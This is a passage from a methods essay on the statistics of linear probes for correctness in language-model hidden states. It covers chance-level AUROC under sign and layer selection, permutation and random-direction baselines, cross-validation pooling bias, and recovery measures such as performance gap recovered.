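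Averaging over test sets can hide such a reversal. Sadhu and colleagues fitted a direction on seven datasets about harmful content and tested it on four about compliance. The mean AUROC was 0.476, which looks like chance, but the individual results included 0.784 for general regulation, 0.294 for finance and 0.314 for law. With 122 finance cases split evenly between the classes, 0.294 is almost four standard deviations below 0.5, too far for label noise to plausibly explain.

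### Choosing the sign on the test data

Suppose a researcher gets an AUROC of 0.42, decides that the sign must be the wrong way round, and reports 0.58. Anyone who does this whenever the result is below 0.5 reports the larger of $A$ and $1 - A$, which can never be less than 0.5. If the null distribution is roughly bell-shaped, the expected value of the reported AUROC is

$$0.5 + \text{SD}\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.5 + 0.8\,\text{SD}$$

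For 50 correct and 50 incorrect outputs, that is 0.546. For 12 and 188, it is 0.569.

A supervised probe normally gets its sign from the training labels, so this problem doesn't arise. Some unsupervised methods find an axis along which true and false statements differ but can't tell which end is "true", so the sign has to be chosen separately. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) choose it using labelled examples from the data they fitted the probe on, reversing the weights if the AUROC there is below 0.5. When there is no signal, a sign chosen on separate data is as likely to be wrong as right on the test data, so the expected test AUROC stays at 0.5.

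### Choosing the best layer

Picking a layer by its test AUROC raises chance level further, because there are more options than two. Suppose a researcher fits a probe at each of 29 layers, tests all of them on 50 correct and 50 incorrect outputs, and reports the best result. If there were no signal and the layers were independent, the highest of the 29 AUROCs would average about two standard deviations above 0.5, or 0.62. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their AUROCs rise and fall together and the true figure is lower. How much lower depends on the model and the data, and a permutation test can measure it:

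1. Fit and test a probe at every layer with the real labels, and record the highest AUROC on held-out data.
2. Shuffle the labels.
3. Fit and test a new probe at every layer with the shuffled labels, choose the best layer again, and record its AUROC.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 $B$ times and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles that match or beat the real result}}{B + 1}$$

The 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the real labels as one of the possible arrangements, so $p$ can't be zero.

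Vicidomini followed this procedure with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers plus an embedding layer. The data were 45 pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single word or phrase. To find the truth direction, Vicidomini subtracted one statement's hidden state from the other's in each pair and took the dominant direction of these differences. At the best layer, the AUROC was 0.938.

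To build the null distribution, Vicidomini randomly swapped the "true" and "false" labels within pairs 200 times and rescanned all 29 layers each time. The highest AUROC across layers averaged 0.588, with a 95th percentile of 0.664. By the formula, the 95th percentile for a fixed score on 45 true and 45 false statements is about 0.60. None of the 200 runs reached the observed 0.938, so $p$ is 1/201, or about 0.005.

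That is the smallest value 200 shuffles can give, and Vicidomini got it for three datasets with very different AUROCs: 0.938, 0.792 and 0.638. So the $p$-value is evidence of some signal but doesn't measure how strong it is. The 0.638 came from 250 pairs. With only 45, it would have been within the range of chance. The test also doesn't correct the AUROC. If researchers choose a layer because it did best on certain data, its AUROC on those data is likely to be a little too high, even when the signal is real.

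### Shuffling only the test labels

Fitting the probe once and shuffling the labels afterwards takes much less compute than refitting it for each shuffle, since only the AUROC needs recomputing. But this gives the null distribution for a fixed score, so it leaves out any contribution from the fitting.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a researcher mistakenly tests an unpenalised logistic probe with 2,560 weights on the 200 outputs it was trained on. The probe can rank these outputs perfectly whatever their labels. Shuffling the labels after the fit gives AUROCs around 0.5, so the perfect score looks highly significant. Refitting the probe on each set of shuffled labels gives an AUROC of 1 every time, which reveals the mistake.

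In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained difference-in-means probes to predict whether programs would pass their tests. The programs came from models that write code by filling in masked text over several steps. For DiffuCoder-7B, the best layer had an AUROC of 0.842 on 95 attempts at 19 problems. They shuffled the labels 200 times and chose a new best layer each time, but kept the probes they had fitted on the real labels. For some later comparisons of final layers, they also fixed the best layer before shuffling.

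They acknowledge that a proper null would require refitting, and they make no claims about statistical significance. The score of 0.842 would probably remain significant under a stricter test. They compare only attempts at the same problem and average over problems. With five attempts at each of 19 problems, the standard deviation of this average under chance is 0.07 to 0.08. The result is more than four standard deviations above 0.5, and choosing the best of about 30 layers would typically raise a chance score by no more than two. The result for another of their models, GLM-4.5-Air, is less certain because its probe scored 0.56.

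How much refitting matters also depends on the type of probe. In Vicidomini's method, swapping the labels of a pair turns a difference such as $(3, 1)$ into $(-3, -1)$. Reversing vectors in a set doesn't change their dominant direction, so the swaps can change only the sign of the final direction. With logistic regression or a difference in means, every shuffle changes the weights.

### Random directions

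Another null baseline keeps the real labels but replaces the trained probe's weights with random ones. It tests whether training was needed to find the link between hidden states and labels, whereas a shuffled-label test checks whether the procedure could have produced the observed AUROC without any such link. A trained probe can pass the shuffled-label test easily and still do no better than random weights.

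Without any selection, random directions have an average AUROC of exactly 0.5, because each direction is as likely as its opposite. If one has an AUROC of 0.8, the other has 0.2. So the important quantity is the width of the AUROC distribution, which depends on the geometry of the hidden states.

Suppose two classes are three standard deviations apart along one direction in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of a hidden state in Qwen2.5-7B. If the hidden states vary equally in every dimension, the classes are only about $3/\sqrt{3584} = 0.05$ standard deviations apart along a random direction, which gives an AUROC of around 0.51. But if nearly all the variation lies along the direction that separates the classes, almost any random direction gives an AUROC near 0.98 or 0.02. Real hidden states are somewhere in between, with a few dimensions that vary far more than the rest.

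Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, found a very wide distribution in an experiment on how models handle text that contradicts what they know. Yen altered a year in each of 176 biographies, then told Qwen2.5-7B to split the texts into separate claims and correct any errors. The model restored the original year in 108 claims and copied the altered one in 62. The probe had to tell these two groups apart, which is not a test of correctness in the usual sense. The probe came from a different dataset, in which a passage contradicts the known answer to a question.

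With 108 and 62 examples, the formula gives a 95% range of 0.41 to 0.59 for a score unrelated to the labels. At the last layer, the 95% range for random directions was 0.09 to 0.91. Here is how the trained probe compares at four of the layers:

| Layer | Trained probe | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 28 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

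All four results would look like clear successes compared with 0.59, but only the last layer beats the random directions. Shuffling the test labels did not reveal this. When Yen shuffled them 2,000 times and took the best layer each time, $p$ was 0.0005, the lowest value possible with that many shuffles.

Even the result at layer 28 depends on how Yen drew the random directions. Testing 21 layers makes it more likely that at least one will have a low $p$-value by chance, so Yen applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest $p$-value by 21, the next smallest by 20, and so on. The corrected $p$-value at layer 28 was 0.02 when Yen drew directions evenly from the whole space. It rose to 0.15 when the directions followed the variation in the claims' hidden states, which made the null range even wider.

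Yen also retrained the probe on shuffled training labels and tested it against the real labels. The original probe exceeded the resulting range at four layers, whereas it exceeded the range for random directions at one. But with only 100 retrained probes per layer, the smallest possible $p$-value was 1/101, or 0.21 after multiplying by 21 for the corrected test. Yen would have needed at least 420 probes per layer to get below 0.05.

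The range is probably wide partly because the two groups were very easy to separate. Probes that Yen trained directly on the claims had AUROCs of 0.98 to 1.00 at every layer. If two classes differ throughout the hidden state, many arbitrary directions will reflect that difference.

### Selection with random directions

A random direction can score well above 0.5 if researchers use real labels to choose its sign or layer, even when those labels come from separate data. With separate data, this happens only if the hidden states contain information about the labels. Most directions then give one class slightly higher scores on average, and the same class tends to score higher in similar datasets.

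Mallen and colleagues built such a baseline after Fabien Roger found that some probes with random weights got high AUROCs when only their sign was chosen. They had fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". Their probes had to recover the true answer in Bob's prompts, so the experiment tests probes for a model's knowledge rather than for the correctness of its output. They drew ten million random directions, chose each sign using easy questions with Alice, and tested the directions on hard questions with Bob. They found that directions that separated true from false reasonably well were "somewhat common".

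Sadhu and colleagues measured the effect of choosing a layer. For each of 20 areas of regulation, they drew 200 random directions and put them through the same search as their real probe, choosing the best of 17 layers on validation data and scoring the direction on separate test data. The random directions had an average test AUROC of 0.714. A baseline that went through a larger search had a higher floor of 0.775.

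The floor is high even on separate test data because the random directions at the chosen layers really do separate compliant cases from violations, including new ones. Using separate data removes luck from noise in the labels, but it doesn't remove this real separation. If noise were the cause, the effect should shrink as the dataset grows, but Sadhu and colleagues found that it levels off. For movie reviews, where the task is to tell positive from negative, random directions still averaged 0.586 with 2,000 pairs.

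Their real probe had an AUROC of 0.952, and they argue that readers should compare this with 0.714 rather than 0.5. The 0.714 baseline is right for judging how much the labelled examples contributed to the direction, because random weights and a choice of layer are enough to reach it. The 0.952 needs no adjustment as a measure of how well the finished detector ranks new cases, and the chance baseline for that is still 0.5, the AUROC that scores unrelated to the labels would get.

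The floor also can't be carried over from one study to another. In unrelated tests on true and false statements and on movie reviews, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, compared with 0.49 to 0.51 when there was no choice of layer. Even within the compliance study, the average floor was only 0.557 when the probe was tested on a kind of data it hadn't seen. In one of those tests, on legal questions, the real probe scored 0.549 and the random directions scored 0.555.

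### Pooling scores from cross-validation

Cross-validation can instead lower the chance level. It divides the outputs into folds and scores each fold with a probe trained on the others. Researchers with little data often pool the scores from all folds and compute a single AUROC. This compares outputs scored by different probes, and the expected AUROC is below 0.5 when there is no signal.

Suppose there are 10 correct and 10 incorrect outputs, each output is its own fold, and the probe learns only the share of correct outputs in its training data. When the held-out output is correct, 9 of the other 19 are correct, so the probe gives it a score of 0.474. When it is incorrect, 10 of the other 19 are correct, so the score is 0.526. Every correct output therefore ranks below every incorrect one, and the pooled AUROC is 0.

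Larger folds weaken the effect but don't remove it. If the same 20 outputs are split into two folds, the first might have 6 correct and 4 incorrect outputs, and the second 4 correct and 6 incorrect. Every output in the first fold then scores 0.4, the share of correct outputs in the second, and every output in the second fold scores 0.6. The pooled AUROC is 0.40. Computing an AUROC for each fold and averaging the two gives 0.5, because all the scores within a fold tie.

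In *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007) analysed this problem in gene-expression data, where samples are few and hard to classify. If a test fold contains more than its share of one class, the training data must contain less than its share. They found that the resulting bias can be much larger and more frequent for AUROC than for error rate. A logistic probe is susceptible to this bias because its constant $b$ shifts with the share of correct outputs in the training data. The shift can hide a weak signal, but it is small compared with the differences between scores when the signal is strong.

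Giving every fold the same proportion of correct outputs reduces the bias, but this is impossible when each fold is a single output. Computing AUROC within each fold avoids comparing scores from different probes, but a small fold may contain only one class, which leaves its AUROC undefined. A third option is to hold out one correct and one incorrect output, train on the rest, compare the two scores, and repeat for every such pair. Each comparison has an expected value of 0.5 when there is no signal, but 50 correct and 50 incorrect outputs require training 2,500 probes.

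Correctness data often contain several answers to each question, and these should stay in the same fold so that the probe isn't tested on questions it saw in training. Grouping the answers can make the pooling problem worse, because a hard question can add many incorrect answers to one fold. Miglani and colleagues avoid this by comparing only attempts at the same programming problem. The same probe scores all of these attempts, so a shift in its constant affects them equally and doesn't change their order.

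Paired designs keep the proportions equal automatically. In Vicidomini's data, each pair has one true and one false statement and is kept in the same fold, so half the statements in every fold are true. Swapping labels within pairs preserves this balance in the permutation test, whereas shuffling labels freely across the dataset would not.

Splitting matched pairs between the training and test sets can push results far below chance for a different reason. Yen's data consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with opposite labels. When a random split separated a pair, the probe tended to give the test prompt the label of its near-copy in the training set, which was always wrong. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%, and it rose to 56% once Yen kept each pair in the same set.

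## Formulas for recovered performance

Suppose a full probe has an AUROC of 0.80, a reduced probe has 0.70, and a surface baseline that reads only the text has 0.60. The reduced probe scores 0.10 lower than the full one, but that difference alone doesn't tell readers how much of the full probe's performance is left. Researchers therefore convert it to a percentage, using one of four formulas with the same form:

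$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A - L}{U - L}$$

Here $A$ is the AUROC of the probe under study, $L$ is the AUROC that counts as 0%, and $U$ is the AUROC that counts as 100%. The formulas differ only in their choice of $L$ and $U$, yet for this reduced probe they give anything from 25% to 88%:

| Measure | 0% | 100% | Negative | Above 100% | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ratio | AUROC of 0 | Equal to the full probe | Impossible | Better than the full probe | 88% |
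| Chance-corrected recovery | AUROC of 0.5 | Equal to the full probe | AUROC below 0.5 | Better than the full probe | 67% |
| Performance gap recovered (PGR) | Equal to a measured floor | Equal to a measured ceiling | Worse than the floor | Better than the ceiling | 50% |
| Headroom closed | Equal to a baseline | AUROC of 1 | Worse than the baseline | Impossible | 25% |

In the example, the surface baseline is both the floor for PGR and the baseline for headroom closed, and the full probe is the ceiling for PGR. The table assumes that $U$ is larger than $L$.

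### The raw ratio

The raw ratio divides the reduced probe's AUROC by the full probe's. It is 0% when the reduced probe's AUROC is 0, which means the probe scores every incorrect output above every correct one. That is a perfect ranking with the sign reversed, so it's an odd choice to represent no recovered performance.

If the full probe has an AUROC of 0.80, a reduced probe at chance has a raw ratio of 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The same reduced probe gets 53% if the full probe's AUROC is 0.95 and 83% if it is 0.60, so the raw ratio overstates recovered performance most when the full probe is weak.

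Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, describe a similar problem in genomics. They study methods that highlight the stretch of DNA a model relied on. Researchers score these methods by how much of a protein's known binding site the highlighted stretch covers. A random stretch also covers some of the site, and how much depends on the site's length. Across 268 proteins, the expected overlap ranges from 0.0118 to 0.0427, so the same raw score can mean different things for two proteins. Han and Kim correct a score $s$ for its chance level $\pi$ with

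$$\frac{s - \pi}{1 - \pi}$$

which they take from the adjusted Rand index, a measure of agreement between two ways of grouping the same items.

They argue that this correction overturns an earlier study's classification of five proteins. In their own measurements, however, the same three proteins score far above the other two, in the same order, before and after correction. The chance levels they subtract are only 4% to 7%, so a score of 0.5 changes little. The correction matters much more for AUROC, where chance is 0.5.

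### Chance-corrected recovery

Setting $\pi$ to 0.5 in Han and Kim's formula turns an AUROC of $A$ into $2A - 1$. This is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that the probe ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order, with ties counting for neither. Chance-corrected recovery is the reduced probe's value divided by the full probe's:

$$\frac{2A_{\text{reduced}} - 1}{2A_{\text{full}} - 1} = \frac{A_{\text{reduced}} - 0.5}{A_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

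Out of 100 pairs without ties, a full probe with an AUROC of 0.80 ranks 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly, a difference of 60. A reduced probe with an AUROC of 0.70 ranks 70 correctly and 30 incorrectly, a difference of 40, which is 67% of the full probe's difference.

Subhnil and colleagues' text classifier scored 0.77 and their hidden-state probe scored 0.81. The raw ratio is 95%, but chance-corrected recovery is 0.27/0.31, or 87%. The text features still account for most of the probe's lead over chance, but the correction raises the share they leave out from 5% to 13%.

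A small negative value usually means that the reduced probe is uninformative. Han and Kim interpret their corrected scores of about −0.04 this way, not as evidence that a method avoids the binding site. A reduced AUROC of 0.48 with a full probe at 0.80 gives −7%, which is also hard to distinguish from zero unless the test set is large. A reduced AUROC of 0.20 gives −100%, but reversing the sign of that probe's scores makes it rank outputs as well as the full probe.

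Recovery can exceed 100%. Vankadaru and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.807 with 500 random neurons and 0.769 with the full layer, which is a recovery of 114%. Recovery can also be high because the full probe barely works. If the full probe has an AUROC of 0.52 and the reduced one 0.53, recovery is 150%, although both results may be noise. If the AUROCs are 0.40 and 0.45, both probes are below chance, but the formula gives 50% because the negative signs cancel. The percentage is only worth computing if the full probe is clearly better than chance.

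### Headroom closed

If a baseline with AUROC $B$ replaces chance in Han and Kim's formula, the result is headroom closed:

$$\frac{A - B}{1 - B}$$

This formula measures how much of the gap between the baseline and a perfect ranking a probe closes. It doesn't include a full probe's score, so it can't show how much of a full probe's performance is retained. It is better suited to showing what one method adds to another. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare probes on a model's own hidden states with the best probes on other models' representations.

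*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) applies the same formula to the success rates of a model that trains on its own solutions. A type of problem with a low initial success rate has more room to improve, so it tends to gain more percentage points from the same effort. Dividing by the remaining room may not fully correct for this, so the study also tracks a comparison type with a similarly low starting rate. It attributes a gain to the weakness under study only if the gain exceeds that of the comparison type.

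Dividing by the headroom makes small differences in AUROC look large when the baseline is close to 1. Going from 0.80 to 0.81 closes 5% of the headroom, while going from 0.98 to 0.99 closes 50%. A probe at 0.96 with a baseline of 0.98 scores −100%. The formula also sets the maximum AUROC at 1, which may be unattainable if some of the correctness labels are wrong.

### The origin of PGR

PGR comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study at OpenAI. They wanted to know whether humans could supervise models more capable than themselves, and they used a small model as a stand-in for the human. The procedure has three steps:

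1. Train a small model on true labels. Its test performance is the weak performance.
2. Have the small model label new examples, and train a large model on those labels, errors included. The large model's test performance is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train the same large model on true labels. Its test performance is the strong ceiling.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out the measure as

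$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

With a weak performance of 60%, a weak-to-strong performance of 70% and a ceiling of 80%, PGR is 50%. A PGR of 0% means the large model does no better than its supervisor, which would happen if it copied all of the supervisor's answers. A PGR of 100% means it does as well as if it had trained on true labels.

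Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language classification tasks, chess puzzles and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. PGR was positive in almost every setting. On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median PGR was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when they changed the training objective to reward the large model for making confident predictions, even where these contradicted the supervisor. On the preference task, PGR was usually around 10%.

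How researchers select a model can also change PGR. On the language tasks, stopping training when the large model did best on true labels added 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Burns and colleagues call this cheating because nobody has the true labels in the situation they want to imitate.

### PGR for probes

Mallen and colleagues adapted the measure to probes on their own models, which answer correctly for "Alice" and make systematic errors for "Bob". They built 12 datasets, each with its own rule for Bob's errors. For squaring problems, Bob accepts an answer whose first digit is one too high. For questions about capitals, he thinks a region's capital is its most populous city. They excluded one dataset from the main test because its easy questions all had the same label.

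In that test, they trained each probe on Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of a dataset, and tested it against the true answers to Bob's hard questions, the hardest quarter. The probe therefore had to generalize both to harder questions and to a model that no longer gave truthful answers.

The floor and ceiling are also probes, both on the model's final layer:

- For the floor, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, then measured how well its scores ranked Bob's hard questions by the truth.
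- For the ceiling, they trained a probe on the true answers in Alice's prompts and tested it on Alice's hard questions.

They preferred probes to the model's own answers because fine-tuning might not have taught the model to separate Alice from Bob completely, but they found both gave similar results.

These endpoints change what 0% means. In the weak-to-strong study, the large model trains on the supervisor's errors and could learn to copy them. Mallen and colleagues' transferred probe never sees Bob's labels. It gets 0% if it ranks true answers above false ones no more reliably than a probe that predicts what Bob would say.

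The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs. For each question, it reads two hidden states, one with each possible answer attached. Its average AUROC was 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The four formulas turn this one result into very different percentages:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratio | 0.79 / 0.87 | 91% |
| Chance-corrected recovery | (0.79 − 0.50) / (0.87 − 0.50) | 78% |
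| PGR | (0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) | 76% |
| Headroom closed, with the floor as baseline | (0.79 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) | 55% |

Mallen and colleagues report a PGR of 75%, which differs slightly from the 76% here because the AUROCs in the table are rounded.

A logistic probe trained on true answers in Bob's own prompts reached a PGR of 98.4%. The final layer therefore contains almost as much linearly readable information about the truth for Bob as for Alice. This suggests that the transferred probe falls short mainly because its weights don't carry over perfectly to Bob's prompts.

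### Choosing the floor and the ceiling

PGR and chance-corrected recovery nearly agree on the averages because the average floor, 0.53, is close to 0.5. On individual datasets they can be far apart. The following figures are for logistic regression on the last token of the prompt, with the probe's AUROC worked out from its PGR and the rounded endpoints:

| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | Probe | PGR | Chance-corrected recovery | Raw ratio |
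|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 59% | 28% | 72% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Capitals | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.85 | −93% | 82% | 92% |

The floor for squaring is far below chance because the answers Bob accepts are wrong and the right answers are among those he rejects, so a probe that follows Bob ranks many pairs in the wrong order. Even a probe at chance level would have a PGR of (0.50 − 0.26)/0.56, or 43%. The 59% fairly measures the probe's improvement over trusting Bob's answers, but the 28% is more informative about how well it finds correct answers.

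The floor should be the score the probe has to improve on. Chance suits the question of how much ranking ability a reduced input keeps, and a surface baseline suits the question of how much of the hidden states' advantage over text it keeps. If the question is what labelled training data contribute, the floor could be the score of random directions that went through the same layer search. In Sadhu and colleagues' compliance study, such directions scored 0.714 and the full probe scored 0.952. With that floor, a reduced probe scoring 0.833 would have a PGR of 50%, compared with a chance-corrected recovery of 74%.

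The ceiling also has to be chosen carefully. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) measures how well a chain of AI agents recovers from an error at an early stage. It defines recovery as accuracy with the error divided by accuracy without it. Some modifications to the pipeline also change its error-free accuracy, so the study computes the ratio with both the original and the modified pipeline's error-free accuracy as the ceiling. The modification changed nothing in 22 of 48 error-free runs, but for Llama 3.1 8B it moved the ceiling by up to 39 of 120 items, so using the original ceiling would have given a misleading ratio.

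Researchers can make the same mistake in probe studies if they tune the layer or weight penalty for the reduced probe but keep the full probe's settings from an earlier experiment. Part of the recovery then comes from better tuning. The two probes also need the same test questions, since easier questions for the reduced probe would raise its AUROC without raising the ceiling.

### Small denominators

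The probe has a PGR of −93% on capitals even though its AUROC is about 0.85. The floor is 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, so the probe is about 0.04 below the floor, and the gap between floor and ceiling is also only about 0.04. Because this gap is so small, rounding changes the PGR a lot. If the probe's AUROC were exactly 0.85, endpoints that round to 0.89 and 0.93 could give any PGR from −70% to −150%.

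Each question in the authors dataset is whether a given person wrote a given book, and Bob checks only the first name. The floor and ceiling both round to 0.64, so the gap is less than 0.01. PGR across the probing methods runs from 5.38 to −23.80 (538% to −2,380%). If the gap were 0.005, those extremes would correspond to AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.52. The methods do differ, but readers couldn't tell by how much from the PGR values alone.

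Mallen and colleagues explain that Bob's errors on these two datasets are hard for the model to learn. The probe trained to predict his answers therefore ranks examples by truth almost as well as the ceiling does, which leaves hardly any gap to recover. Most of the extreme values elsewhere in the study have the same cause. In a simpler test, which trained probes on Alice's questions of every difficulty and then tested them on Bob's, every PGR above 100% came from capitals or authors.

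When the gap is near zero, it is therefore better to report the three AUROCs without the percentage. Chance-corrected recovery is similarly unstable when the full probe's AUROC is close to 0.5, as is headroom closed when the baseline's AUROC is close to 1. The raw ratio is much more stable because its denominator is never small for a working probe, but that is because it includes the 0.5 that random guessing would score.

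### Averaging before or after dividing

Extreme ratios can also ruin an average. Contrastive Representation Clustering (CRC) is an unsupervised method that looks for the main direction along which the hidden states of statements differ from those of their negations. These are its PGRs on the eleven datasets:

| Dataset | PGR |
|---|---|
| Capitals | −8.43 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.38 |
| Science questions | 0.47 |
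| Sentiment of reviews | 0.82 |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.37 |
| Authors | −19.47 |
| Addition | 0.92 |
| Subtraction | 0.63 |
| Multiplication | 0.73 |
| Modular addition | 0.42 |
| Squaring | 0.66 |

The mean of these ratios is about −2.05, which would put CRC far below the floor. The mean is 0.60 for the nine datasets other than capitals and authors. Mallen and colleagues report 0.54 because they first average the AUROCs, floors and ceilings across datasets, then divide once.

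They give two reasons for this order. Their estimates of the floor and ceiling are noisy, and when the two are close, a little noise can make the ratio arbitrarily large, whether positive or negative. They also care more about the PGR of the whole population than about the average of PGRs for separate datasets or models.

Dividing last amounts to a weighted average. If dataset $i$ has a gap of $g_i = U_i - L_i$ between its ceiling and floor, then

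$$\frac{\sum_i (A_i - L_i)}{\sum_i (U_i - L_i)} = \frac{\sum_i g_i\,\text{PGR}_i}{\sum_i g_i}$$

The gap for squaring is 0.56, so squaring gets 14 times as much weight as capitals, and the authors dataset gets almost none. This suits Mallen and colleagues' purpose, since a probe can only add something where Bob's answers are misleading. But their 0.54 mostly describes the datasets with the widest gaps, and someone who cared about all eleven equally would need a different summary. Burns and colleagues took the median of the ratios across their language tasks, which also limits the effect of extreme values and gives 0.47 for CRC.

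Averaging AUROCs across datasets before computing the PGR can hide errors, because results above and below the target can cancel. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) describes this problem for models that have seen a benchmark's questions in training, where researchers try to undo the advantage and then compare the model with a clean one. If the fix leaves half the questions too low and the other half too high by the same amount, the average difference is zero even though no question is back at its proper level. The same can happen with probes. Suppose the floor is 0.60 and the ceiling 0.80 on two datasets, and a reduced probe scores 0.70 on one and 0.90 on the other. The PGR of the averages is 100%, but the separate values are 50% and 150%. It is safer to report the AUROCs for each dataset alongside the combined percentage.

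### Recovery depends on the scale

Even with sensible endpoints, the percentage depends on the choice of AUROC as the performance measure. Another common measure is $d'$ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average scores of correct and incorrect outputs, in standard deviations. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, an exact formula relates AUROC to $d'$.

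Take one correct and one incorrect output at random. The difference between their scores is also normal, with mean $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ and variance $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use the same relation for linear probes. If the two classes have different variances, it still holds with $\sigma^2$ as their average.

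Now suppose AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.75. The first corresponds to a $d'$ of 1.81 and the second to 0.95, so there are three answers to how much is left:

| Scale | Full probe | Reduced probe | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC above chance | 0.40 | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| $d'$ | 1.81 | 0.95 | 53% |
| $d'$ squared | 3.28 | 0.91 | 28% |

All three measures are zero at chance and increase together, so they always rank probes in the same order. They give different percentages for recovered performance because AUROC flattens out as it approaches 1, while $d'$ keeps growing.

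Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, report both measures for real probes. They trained a probe at every layer, mostly to tell true statements from false ones, and combined the layers' scores with fitted weights. They compared this with the single layer that looked best on the training data. These are the shares that the single layer kept in two of their tests:

| | Llama 2 7B, HELM | Qwen2.5 32B, TrueFalse |
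|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all layers | 0.879 | 0.985 |
| AUROC, single layer | 0.836 | 0.975 |
| Share of AUROC above chance | 89% | 98% |
| Share of $d'$ | 82% | 83% |
| Share of $d'$ squared | 68% | 70% |

The two models lose about the same amount in $d'$, although Qwen seems to lose almost nothing in AUROC, largely because both of its probes are near the top of that scale.

The formula assumes that probe scores are normally distributed within each class, which is only approximately true. Ying and colleagues found that scores from probes on language-model activations were largely normal. Guo and colleagues found that the formula's AUROC differed from the observed value by 0.002 to 0.016, with the largest errors on TrueFalse. On that dataset, the simple average of all Qwen's layers had a $d'$ 8% lower than that of the fitted weights, but an AUROC 0.0002 higher. If both probes' scores were exactly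 normal, $d'$ and AUROC would rank the probes in the same order.

Two sets of neurons with no overlap can each recover about 80% of the performance of the full set, so a recovery of 80% does not mean 80% of the information about correctness. Ying and colleagues note that the best linear probe has a squared $d'$ of $\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the class averages and $\Sigma$ is the average covariance within the classes. If the neurons vary independently within each class, this is the sum of each neuron's own squared $d'$. Suppose 100 such neurons are equally informative and together give an AUROC of 0.90. Any 50 of them have half the squared $d'$, which gives an AUROC of 0.818 and a chance-corrected recovery of 79%. The other 50 also recover 79%, so the two recoveries add up to 158%.

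If the second 50 neurons were exact copies of the first 50, each half would recover 100%. When recovery is 79%, the missing neurons might therefore hold as much information as the ones that remain, or nothing new, so the other 21% isn't their share of the information. Squared $d'$ adds up when neurons are independent, but in real hidden states they usually aren't, so its shares don't add up either. Recovery on any of these scales compares how well two probes separate the classes, and papers should state which scale they used.

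### Recovery as a rule for choosing layers

A recovery percentage can still be a useful cutoff, since a cutoff only has to define how much loss is acceptable. Mallen and colleagues use one to decide which layer to probe. They had found that probes on middle layers transferred better from Alice to Bob than probes on late layers, which sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth. Early layers contained little signal. So they wanted the earliest layer that still worked well, and defined the informative layers as those where

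$$\text{AUROC}(l) - 0.5 \ge 0.95\,(\text{AUROC}_{\max} - 0.5)$$

Here $\text{AUROC}(l)$ is the validation AUROC at layer $l$ on the kind of data the probe trained on, and $\text{AUROC}_{\max}$ is the highest value at any layer. The Earliest Informative Layer is the first layer with a chance-corrected recovery of at least 95%, where the probe at the best layer serves as the full probe.

If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, the cutoff is 0.88. Suppose layers 10 to 14 score 0.84, 0.87, 0.885, 0.90 and 0.89, and all earlier layers score lower. The rule picks layer 12, the first to reach the cutoff, although layer 13 has the highest AUROC. A cutoff at 95% of the raw AUROC would be 0.855 and would pick layer 11. This raw version fails when the signal is weak. If the best layer scored 0.52, the cutoff would be 0.494, and layers at chance level would pass.

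Mallen and colleagues use the middle layer if no layer qualifies, which can only happen when every layer scores below 0.5. If the best layer scores 0.5 or above, it always qualifies. If it scores 0.48, the left side of the inequality is −0.02 and the right side is −0.019, so even the best layer does not satisfy the inequality.

The 95% cutoff is also more lenient for strong probes. If scores are normally distributed, a layer at the cutoff keeps 92% of the best layer's class separation, $d'$, when the best AUROC is 0.90, but only 78% when it is 0.99 and the cutoff is 0.966. Mallen and colleagues accept some loss on familiar data in return for better transfer, which may be reasonable. However, they proposed the rule partly because of how layers had transferred in their own experiments. So although the rule doesn't use Bob's labels to pick a layer, their PGR results are not an independent test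 of whether preferring early layers is a good idea.

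## Probes on fewer neurons, directions or tokens

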